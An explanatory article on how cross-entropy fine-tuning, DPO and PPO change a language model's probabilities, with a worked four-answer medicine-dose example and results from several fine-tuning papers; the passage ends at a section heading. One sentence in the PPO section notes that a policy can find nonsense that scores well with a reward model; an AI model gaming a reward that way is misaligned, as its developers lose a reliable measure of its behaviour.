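# How cross-entropy, DPO and PPO update a language model: gradient dynamics of preference learning

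## What a training step does to a model's answers

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers teach a language model from judgements of which answers are better. It comes late, after the model has learned from trillions of words of text to continue a passage plausibly. The most plausible continuation is often not the most useful answer, and it is easier to compare answers than to write a formula for usefulness. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the subject gives the example that most people can tell which of two poems is better, though few can write a masterpiece. The judgements come from human raters or, increasingly, from other AI models.

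Three training methods recur in this literature. Cross-entropy training, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of answers that someone has marked as good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In all three, a training step slightly changes the model's parameters, making some answers more probable and others less, so the methods can be compared by how large that change is and which answers it favours. When one wrong answer to a question is harmless and another could kill someone, it also matters whether the method lowers the probability of the dangerous answer more.

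### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks of roughly a word or less. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, the network produces one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over what it might write. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels and only the differences between logits affect the result.

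The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Products like this shrink fast: an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Logarithms turn the product into a sum,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so raising the log-probability of an answer means raising the sum over its tokens.

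### One gradient step

Training uses a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on an example. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a tiny change in each parameter, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is $\Delta\theta = -\eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the step.

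All of a modern model's billions of parameters affect its output through the logits. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient of $\log\pi$ into the product of two factors, the derivative of the logits with respect to the parameters and the derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to the logits. The first factor differs between networks, but the second has the same form for any network with a softmax output, which is why *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) studies it alone.

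It takes two lines to derive. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log \pi(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to some logit $z_k$. The first term contributes 1 if $k = i$ and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $\pi(k)$ again. Collecting these for all $k$:

$$\nabla_z \log \pi(i) = \mathbf{e}_i - \pi$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the one-hot vector for $i$, with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy, DPO and PPO all build their updates out of vectors of this form.

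For the middle token of the toy vocabulary, the vector is $(-0.665,\ 0.755,\ -0.090)$. A step along it raises the chosen logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its token's current probability, so the logit of the most likely other token falls the most. The entries always sum to zero. Li also works out the vector's length, $\sqrt{1 - 2\pi(i) + \sum_j \pi(j)^2}$, which is 1.01 for the middle token and 0.42 for the first. The length goes to zero as $\pi(i)$ approaches 1, and it is largest, near $\sqrt{2}$, when the chosen token is very unlikely and a single other token holds almost all the probability.

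A token's logit and probability can move in opposite directions. After a step of 0.1 times the vector above, the third token's logit falls by 0.009, but its probability rises from 0.0900 to 0.0915 because the leading token's logit falls by much more. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) gives a related result for a step that raises the logit of one token, $b$, by $\eta$, lowers that of another, $a$, by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability of every other token $v$ changes by about $-\eta\,\pi(v)\,(\pi(b) - \pi(a))$, so these tokens lose probability if $b$ was likelier than $a$ and gain it if $b$ was less likely.

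### Coefficient, direction and data

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, put SFT, DPO and PPO into one common form, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, later organised a whole survey around it. Stripped down, an answer $y$ contributes

$$c \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

to the update. The number $c$ is the gradient coefficient. Its absolute value says how hard to push and its sign says whether to push the answer up or down. The direction of the whole update then depends on which answers' log-probabilities appear in it and with which signs. This separation of size from direction is slightly leaky, since $\mathbf{e}_i - \pi$ has a length of its own: the same coefficient moves the logits further on an unlikely answer than on a likely one.

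The methods need different data to set the coefficients in this form. Cross-entropy training uses only preferred answers and gives each one the coefficient 1. DPO uses labelled pairs, with a positive coefficient on the preferred answer and a negative one on the rejected answer. PPO starts from prompts without answers. The policy generates the answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the coefficient depends on how each score compares with the score the training system predicted.

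PPO can't use a constant coefficient of 1, as cross-entropy training does, because it trains on answers sampled from the policy itself. If training raises all of those answers equally, the pushes cancel on average and the model learns nothing, since the average of $\mathbf{e}_i - \pi$ over tokens drawn from $\pi$ is $\pi - \pi = 0$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to drop irrelevant rewards from the gradient. A constant coefficient works for cross-entropy training because the answers come from another source or the bad ones have been removed.

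### From comparisons to rewards

A label on a pair says which answer won and nothing more. To get a numerical reward out of many such labels one needs a model of how raters choose, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, with $r$ a reward that can take any value, turns this into

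$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The middle expression is a softmax over two options with rewards in place of logits, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the rewards are equal, raters pick each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. As with logits, adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

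So the reward gap between two answers here measures how reliably raters prefer one to the other, whatever their reasons. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert presents the formula as a useful approximation that worked early on and remained in use.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a copy of the language model and adding a layer that outputs a single number, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. They then train the reward model to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

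### The classic pipeline and its leash

OpenAI's InstructGPT made a three-stage recipe standard in 2022. Developers first train the model with cross-entropy on demonstrations, roughly 10,000 of them according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then fit a reward model to comparisons (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and finally use PPO to train the policy against that reward model on another 31,000 prompts. DPO replaces the last two stages with a single loss on the preference pairs. Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, and the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training.

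In the PPO stage the policy could in principle chase reward anywhere. The reward model, however, is only accurate on answers resembling those it saw in training, and a policy that strays far enough will find nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

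$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty discourages answers that the reward model cannot score accurately. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

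The penalty falls mainly on answers that the policy has made much more likely than they were under the reference, and hardly at all on those it has made much less likely. If the policy raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, that answer adds $0.1 \times \log 100 \approx 0.46$ to the divergence. If the policy lowers it from 0.1 to 0.001, the answer's own term is about $-0.005$. The total can never be negative, because the lost probability must go to other answers.

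DPO starts from the same objective. Its derivation turns the log-ratio inside the divergence into a reward, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

### Whose answers?

Data are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy when the answers come from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. PPO samples answers from the current model but usually takes several steps on each batch, so the data are strictly on-policy only for the first of those steps. Cross-entropy training on human demonstrations is off-policy. For DPO, it depends on the dataset. The recipe in Rafailov and colleagues samples both answers in each pair from the reference model, which is also the starting point for training, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become more off-policy as the model changes. Many other DPO datasets contain answers from different models.

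Ren and Sutherland (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the policy tends to give its own samples a fairly high probability, while it often gives answers from elsewhere a very low one. This distinction matters to the gradient because unlikely answers have long gradient vectors.

*DeepSeekMath* provides a clean test of how stale samples affect training. It fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers to maths problems, sampled either once from the initial model or continually from the current one. The two versions performed similarly early on, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but the version trained on fresh samples did clearly better later.

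The evidence for DPO is more mixed. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on answers written by a smaller model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own answers did better in 10 of 14 settings. Aya-3B may simply have written weaker answers, which could explain some of the difference, but *CroCo* attributes it to the answers' origin rather than their quality because the gap appeared whichever model supplied the outside data.

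*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) ran two rounds of preference training with every ordering of on-policy and off-policy data and found that which works better depends on the model. Llama-3 did better on its own answers in both rounds, Phi-2 did better on outside answers, and Zephyr did better on its own after a first round on outside ones. The paper suggests that outside answers help a model early in alignment and its own answers help later. Pairs written entirely by other models have also worked in practice. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, expecting the contrast within a pair to matter more than which model wrote it. On-policy pairs therefore seem to be a sensible default for DPO but not a requirement.

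### Four answers about a dose

A small example makes the methods comparable number by number. A user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the policy has four possible answers:

| Answer | Content | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | the correct dose | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| M | a slightly wrong dose, with mild consequences | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| S | a dangerously wrong dose | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| O | no answer | 0.2 | −1.61 |

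The logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, and adding the same constant to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged. The reference model is a copy of the policy at this point, so it gives the same four probabilities and the KL divergence is zero. A rater who compares C with M and a rater who compares C with S will both label C as better, even though one of the errors could put the user in hospital.

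The example treats each answer as one option with its own free logit, so training can change any logit without changing the others, and answers interact only through the softmax. In a real model, an answer is a string of tokens and the same parameters produce every string, so a step on one answer also affects others. Ren and Sutherland first show this effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar images, and because 4s and 9s look alike, the trained network gives images of 4 a higher probability of being a 9. They describe the same effect in language models, where training on one response slightly raises the probability of similar responses. In a real model, the correct dose and the dangerous one might differ by a single zero, and raising the probability of C would probably raise that of S too, by a smaller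 amount.

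## Cross-entropy training on preferred outputs

The simplest way to use a preference label is to keep the preferred answer, discard the rejected one and train the policy to reproduce what remains. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}).$$

A step down this loss moves the logits at each token position along $\mathbf{e}_y - \pi$, the target minus the current prediction.

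Suppose the preferred answer is C, the correct dose. One step with a learning rate of 1, far too large for a real model but easy to see, does this:

| Answer | Push on logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | +0.6 | 0.400 | 0.605 |
| M (mild error) | −0.3 | 0.300 | 0.184 |
| S (dangerous error) | −0.1 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| O (no answer) | −0.2 | 0.200 | 0.136 |

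Training pushes M down three times as hard as S because M is three times as likely. The danger of S does not affect the update. All the wrong answers become rarer, but S shrinks the least, so the dangerous share of wrong-dose answers rises from 25% to 29%.

The loss doesn't include the rejected answer, so preferring C to M produces the same update as preferring C to S, unless developers weight the loss by severity.

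The push also shrinks as the policy learns. When C has a probability of 0.9, its logit rises by 0.1 per unit of learning rate, and at 0.99 it rises by 0.01. If the data contain several answers to the same prompt, the average push is $q - \pi$, where $q$ is each answer's share of the data. The average push reaches zero when the policy matches those shares, so if raters wrongly mark S as the best answer 2% of the time, a fully trained policy in this example will give the dangerous dose 2% of the time.

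### The same update as a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the policy has to produce an answer before it can receive any reward for it, so rare answers contribute little to the average update. Cross-entropy training has no such step. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote its gradient as if the policy did sample its answers, which makes the difference explicit:

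$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y_w]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y)}\;\mathbf{1}[y = y_w]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\right].$$

Only one term of the sum is nonzero, and in that term $\pi(y)$ cancels. The expectation on the right is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 if the sampled answer matches the target token for token and 0 otherwise, even for a correct paraphrase. The factor $1/\pi(y)$ multiplies that reward. In the example, the policy samples C 40% of the time, so each match has a weight of 2.5. A target with probability 0.001 would appear about once in a thousand samples and have a weight of 1,000.

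Without the factor, the expected update would be $\pi(y_w)(\mathbf{e}_{y_w} - \pi)$. For C, this is (+0.24, −0.12, −0.04, −0.08), less than half the cross-entropy update. For the target with probability 0.001, the update to its logit would be about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy training therefore moves the policy strongly towards low-probability targets, while reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward would barely change their logits.

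Wu and colleagues blame this for the tendency of cross-entropy training to memorise its examples and generalise poorly. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "gradient explosion", which seems too strong. The factor $1/\pi(y)$ has no upper limit, but as it grows, the chance of sampling the answer falls in proportion, and cross-entropy training doesn't sample from the model. One token's logit gradient is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$, so the problem is the imbalance between unlikely tokens and expected ones.

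Cross-entropy training also fits a reward other than exact match. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that cross-entropy training is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. On this reading, training produces a reward for every token. They estimate it as the token's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through training. When they changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked wage problem, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens did not change. Training four models further on this reward improved their results on instruction-following tests. Both readings describe the same gradient, so neither can show that the gradient is badly scaled without an experiment that changes the scaling.

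### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues ran that experiment. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big[\pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big]\,\log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}),$$

where sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the weight as a constant. The change takes one line of code. It cancels the factor $1/\pi$ for each token, and the push on the target's logit goes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That push is largest, at 0.25, for tokens with even odds. For a token with probability 0.01, it is a hundred times smaller than under cross-entropy.

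They trained five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

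Cross-entropy training lowered scores on some hard benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 6.68 to 2.48 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, while DFT raised it to 8.56. Another experiment in the same paper, closer to preference learning, used only the answer with the highest average score for each of 10,000 prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset. Training on these answers with cross-entropy lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval coding test from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7.

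The weighting has to be applied to each token separately. The probability of an entire answer is so small that multiplying the loss by it almost stops training. With this weighting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 15.75, slightly below where it started.

Cross-entropy training mostly raised the probabilities of unlikely tokens, whereas DFT pushed some tokens' probabilities towards one and others towards zero. The tokens pushed towards zero were mainly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. That may be harmless in a maths solution, which can be worded in many ways.

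The size of DFT's benefit depends a good deal on the cross-entropy run it is compared with. On the Minerva benchmark, Wu and colleagues measured 20.94 for DFT and 13.04 for cross-entropy. Gan and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from the same dataset and measured 23.75 for DFT and 23.99 for cross-entropy.

### When the unlikely token is the one to learn

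In one of DFT's own tests, on factual questions from real users (Natural Questions), cross-entropy training raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Almost by definition, a model gives a low probability to the tokens that state a fact it doesn't know, and DFT shrinks the updates on those tokens.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, mapped out where each method works. They studied the family of losses $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, for which the push on the target's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and at $\alpha = 1$ its gradient is the same as DFT's. They then chose three subjects that the models knew to different degrees, judged by the average probability the untrained models gave to the tokens of the training answers:

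- Maths, with an average of about 0.8. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.67 with cross-entropy and 36.51 with the DFT-like loss.
- Medicine, with an average of about 0.5. The two losses came out nearly level, at 33.56 and 33.83 for the same model.
- Puzzles in figfont, lettering built out of text characters, with an average of about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after cross-entropy training and none at all with the DFT-like loss.

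The maths runs also included a simpler loss, ordinary cross-entropy that skips every token with a probability below 0.2. It scored 38.16, slightly better than the DFT-like loss. Most of DFT's gain on maths therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, and the policy-gradient argument may matter less than it seems.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token can be unlikely for two reasons. The model may lack knowledge that the token supplies, or it may have a good alternative and the token may be noise, a matter of style or a mistake. Cross-entropy makes a large update in both cases, while DFT makes a small one. No rule based only on the token's probability can distinguish the two cases. This matters for preference data because the preferred answer is only the better of two and can still contain errors.

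They also note that a nonnegative weight can shrink or enlarge a token's effect on the update but never reverse it. Their method first trains the model with cross-entropy, freezes the resulting change to the model, and then learns multipliers for that change. A negative multiplier undoes part of what the model learned and moves the model further in the opposite direction. They train the multipliers only to make the model's predictions more confident. The method beat DFT on maths by 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 points on three Qwen models. According to their analysis, however, extra confidence helps only where the correct option is already ahead, so the method is unlikely to fix a confident error.

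### Keeping the policy from drifting

DFT has a second weakness that builds up over a training run. It weights each token by its current probability, so tokens that become more likely gain weight, while those that started low become less likely and receive even less. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, tracked this by sorting the tokens of 64 held-out answers into five groups by initial probability. During DFT, probabilities in the top groups quickly rose to nearly 1, and those in the bottom groups fell towards zero. Ordinary cross-entropy training showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

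DFT made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more reliable, but on fewer problems. Average accuracy rose to 35.89, against 23.54 with cross-entropy, but the model solved only 53.86% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 55.52% after cross-entropy and 64.12% before training. This also leaves less room for later reinforcement learning to improve the model. Qwen3-8B gained 3.28 points of average accuracy from reinforcement learning after DFT, against 19.5 after cross-entropy, and its final accuracy was lower.

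*PriFT* addresses this by computing the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. This change alone raised the share of problems solved at least once from 53.86% to 68.62%, and average accuracy also rose. A variant drops the probability weights and keeps or skips each target token by rank. It keeps the token if its probability, added to the probabilities of all other tokens that are no more likely, is at least 0.5. In the dose example, it would keep C (total 1.0) and M (0.6) as targets and skip O (0.3) and S (0.1). It always keeps the top-ranked token, however unsure the model is. Neither version helps much with material that is entirely new to the model, because the frozen copy gives that material a low rank and a low probability throughout training.

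Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep DFT's moving weights and add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which reverses the order of the distributions in PPO's penalty. It grows when the policy takes probability away from tokens that the starting model considered likely, so it directly counters DFT's tendency to abandon tokens. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 31.38 to 33.37 with cross-entropy, fell to 29.19 with DFT and rose to 42.03 with the anchored version. Adding the penalty to plain cross-entropy gave only 30.95, so the gain came from combining the penalty with DFT's weights. With 100,000 questions, DFT no longer fell below the starting model, and the anchored version's lead over DFT shrank to about two points.

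Anchoring can also hurt performance. When Gan and colleagues tried it on DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, the model's Minerva score fell from 19.44 to 15.38. Plain cross-entropy lowered the score by less than a point.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) applies PPO's clipping to cross-entropy training. It treats cross-entropy as a policy gradient in which every training token has an advantage of 1, and a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 1.28 times its value in a recent snapshot of the policy. Unlikely tokens tend to hit this limit first because their log-probabilities rise fastest. The snapshot is updated during training, so the policy can still change a lot, but more gradually.

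Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well on maths when trained on it with the proximal method as with cross-entropy (35.93 against 36.80), and it kept far more of its other abilities. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 78.10 to 69.75 under the proximal method and to 33.45 under cross-entropy. Adding a warm-up phase of ordinary cross-entropy before the proximal method improved the maths score but lowered the IFEval score to 33.08.

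### Weighting whole examples

Developers can also change the weight of whole examples rather than individual tokens. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends DFT by giving less weight to examples that fit the current policy poorly. Because the method measures fit by the model's own likelihoods, it should share DFT's trouble with unfamiliar material.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights examples in nearly the opposite direction. Before each update, the model attempts the question twice and an automatic checker marks the attempts. The example's loss is then multiplied by $1 - \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of correct attempts, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this weight estimates the advantage of a correct answer, which is its reward minus the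 model's average reward, or $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's true success rate. Unlike a token's probability, the success rate counts correct solutions that look nothing like the demonstration.

For Qwen3-1.7B on the MATH-500 benchmark, cross-entropy training lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the self-weighted version raised it to 57.4%. Much of the self-weighted version's advantage here came from preserving accuracy on questions the model could already answer. GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt, reached 59.4%, though it trailed the self-weighted version on some competition problems.

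### Similar answers rise together

All these schemes change how strongly an update raises the probabilities of the preferred answer's tokens. The effect on the rejected answer depends on how the network generalises, which the dose example leaves out. To measure this effect, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on the preferred answers to 5,000 prompts from two preference datasets. Every 25 updates, they recorded the log-probabilities of many other answers to 500 of those prompts.

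The preferred answers became more likely throughout training. The rejected answers, which the models were not trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, as did rewordings of the preferred answers and unrelated English sentences. Random strings of words and shuffled versions of the preferred answers became less likely from the start.

Two opposing effects explain these curves. Each update on the preferred answer tends to raise the probability of similar text because they share parameters, but it also puts downward pressure on all other text because probabilities must sum to 1. Early in training, the update is large, and the upward effect outweighs the downward pressure for text that resembles the preferred answer. As the preferred answer becomes likely, $\mathbf{e}_y - \pi$ shrinks, the upward effect weakens, and the downward pressure dominates. Shuffled words resemble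 the preferred answer too little to get much of the upward effect at any stage.

The probability of answering a question with the preferred answer to a *different* training question kept rising throughout training, because training also directly raised that answer's probability for its own question. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one explanation of why fine-tuned models hallucinate, since a model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

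In a real model, the probability of the dangerous dose, S, would probably rise along with that of the correct dose for a while before falling, whereas in the four-answer calculation it falls from the first step. The probability of a harmless refusal would rise less, because a refusal shares few words with the correct dose. To push S down specifically, the update has to include its log-probability with a negative sign, as DPO does, although pushing down an already unlikely answer can also lower the probability of good ones.

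## Direct preference optimisation: the update from a pair of answers

DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It multiplies both changes by a number that shrinks as the preferred answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, derived this number from the KL-penalised objective behind PPO. They also tried a baseline without it, and on a summarisation task the model ended up writing the word "when" over and over. The baseline's loss can keep falling indefinitely, because the log-probability of the rejected answer has no lower limit.

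### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The prompt $x$ stays the same throughout, so the formulas can leave it out. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own answers, which lets them fit into one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

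The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that and adds only a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

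This is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward. In the dose example, suppose C has a reward of 0.1 and the other answers have 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, C's weight grows by a factor of $e$ and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises only to 0.42.

For a real model nobody can compute $Z$, which sums over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by solving for the reward instead:

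$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(m)$, where

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

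Each term in $m$ is an answer's implicit reward, and $m$ is the margin. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the label that the rater actually gave:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m).$$

Writing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

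### A shared coefficient and a direction

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$, and a gradient step is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\;\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{coefficient}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l)\big]}_{\text{direction}}.$$

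Both answers, and every token in them, share the one coefficient. With $\beta = 0.1$ it takes these values:

| Margin | Preferred-to-rejected probability ratio, compared with the reference model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 485 million times lower | 0.088 |
| 0 | unchanged | 0.050 |
| 2 | 485 million times higher | 0.012 |

Long answers can reach ratios this large through small changes in the log-probability of each token. A margin of 2 needs a total change of 20 in log-probability, which is an average of 0.05 per token over two answers of 200 tokens each.

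The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a rater would have chosen the rejected answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, labels it "how wrong". It measures how badly the model ranks the pair, but only relative to the reference model. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a sigmoid weight of one half. A pair whose preferred answer is a thousand times more likely than the rejected one therefore starts with the same coefficient, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, as a pair whose preferred answer is a thousand times less likely. The coefficient cannot exceed $\beta$, so no pair gets more than twice the weight it had at the start of training.

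### One step on the correct and the dangerous dose

Suppose a rater prefers C, the correct dose, to S, the dangerous one. The gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the logits are $\mathbf{e}_C - \pi$ and $\mathbf{e}_S - \pi$. Subtracting one from the other removes $\pi$ and leaves $\mathbf{e}_C - \mathbf{e}_S$. At the start the coefficient is 0.05, and one step with a learning rate of 1 does this:

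| Answer | Push on logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | +0.05 | 0.400 | 0.414 |
| M (mild error) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| S (dangerous error) | −0.05 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| O (no answer) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.197 |

M and O lose a little probability only because the total must stay at 1.

Cross-entropy training pushed S down one-sixth as hard as it pushed C up, and half of the downward push went to M. The DPO step applies all of the downward push to S. The share of wrong-dose answers that are dangerous falls from 25% to 24%, whereas the cross-entropy step raised it to 29%. The rater's label has this effect because S was in the pair. If the rater had compared C with M, the same ±0.05 would have been applied to C and M, and S would have fallen only from 0.100 to 0.099.

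When logits are free, C always gains probability, because its logit rises and no other logit does. The push also fades much more slowly than in cross-entropy training, because $\pi$ does not appear in the update's direction. The update therefore depends only on how far the pair has moved from the reference model, not on how likely C already is. When repeated steps on this pair have raised C's probability to 0.99, the margin is only 0.96 and the coefficient is still 0.028, more than half its starting value. At the same probability, the cross-entropy push on C's logit would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.01.

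### Where the softmax terms stop cancelling

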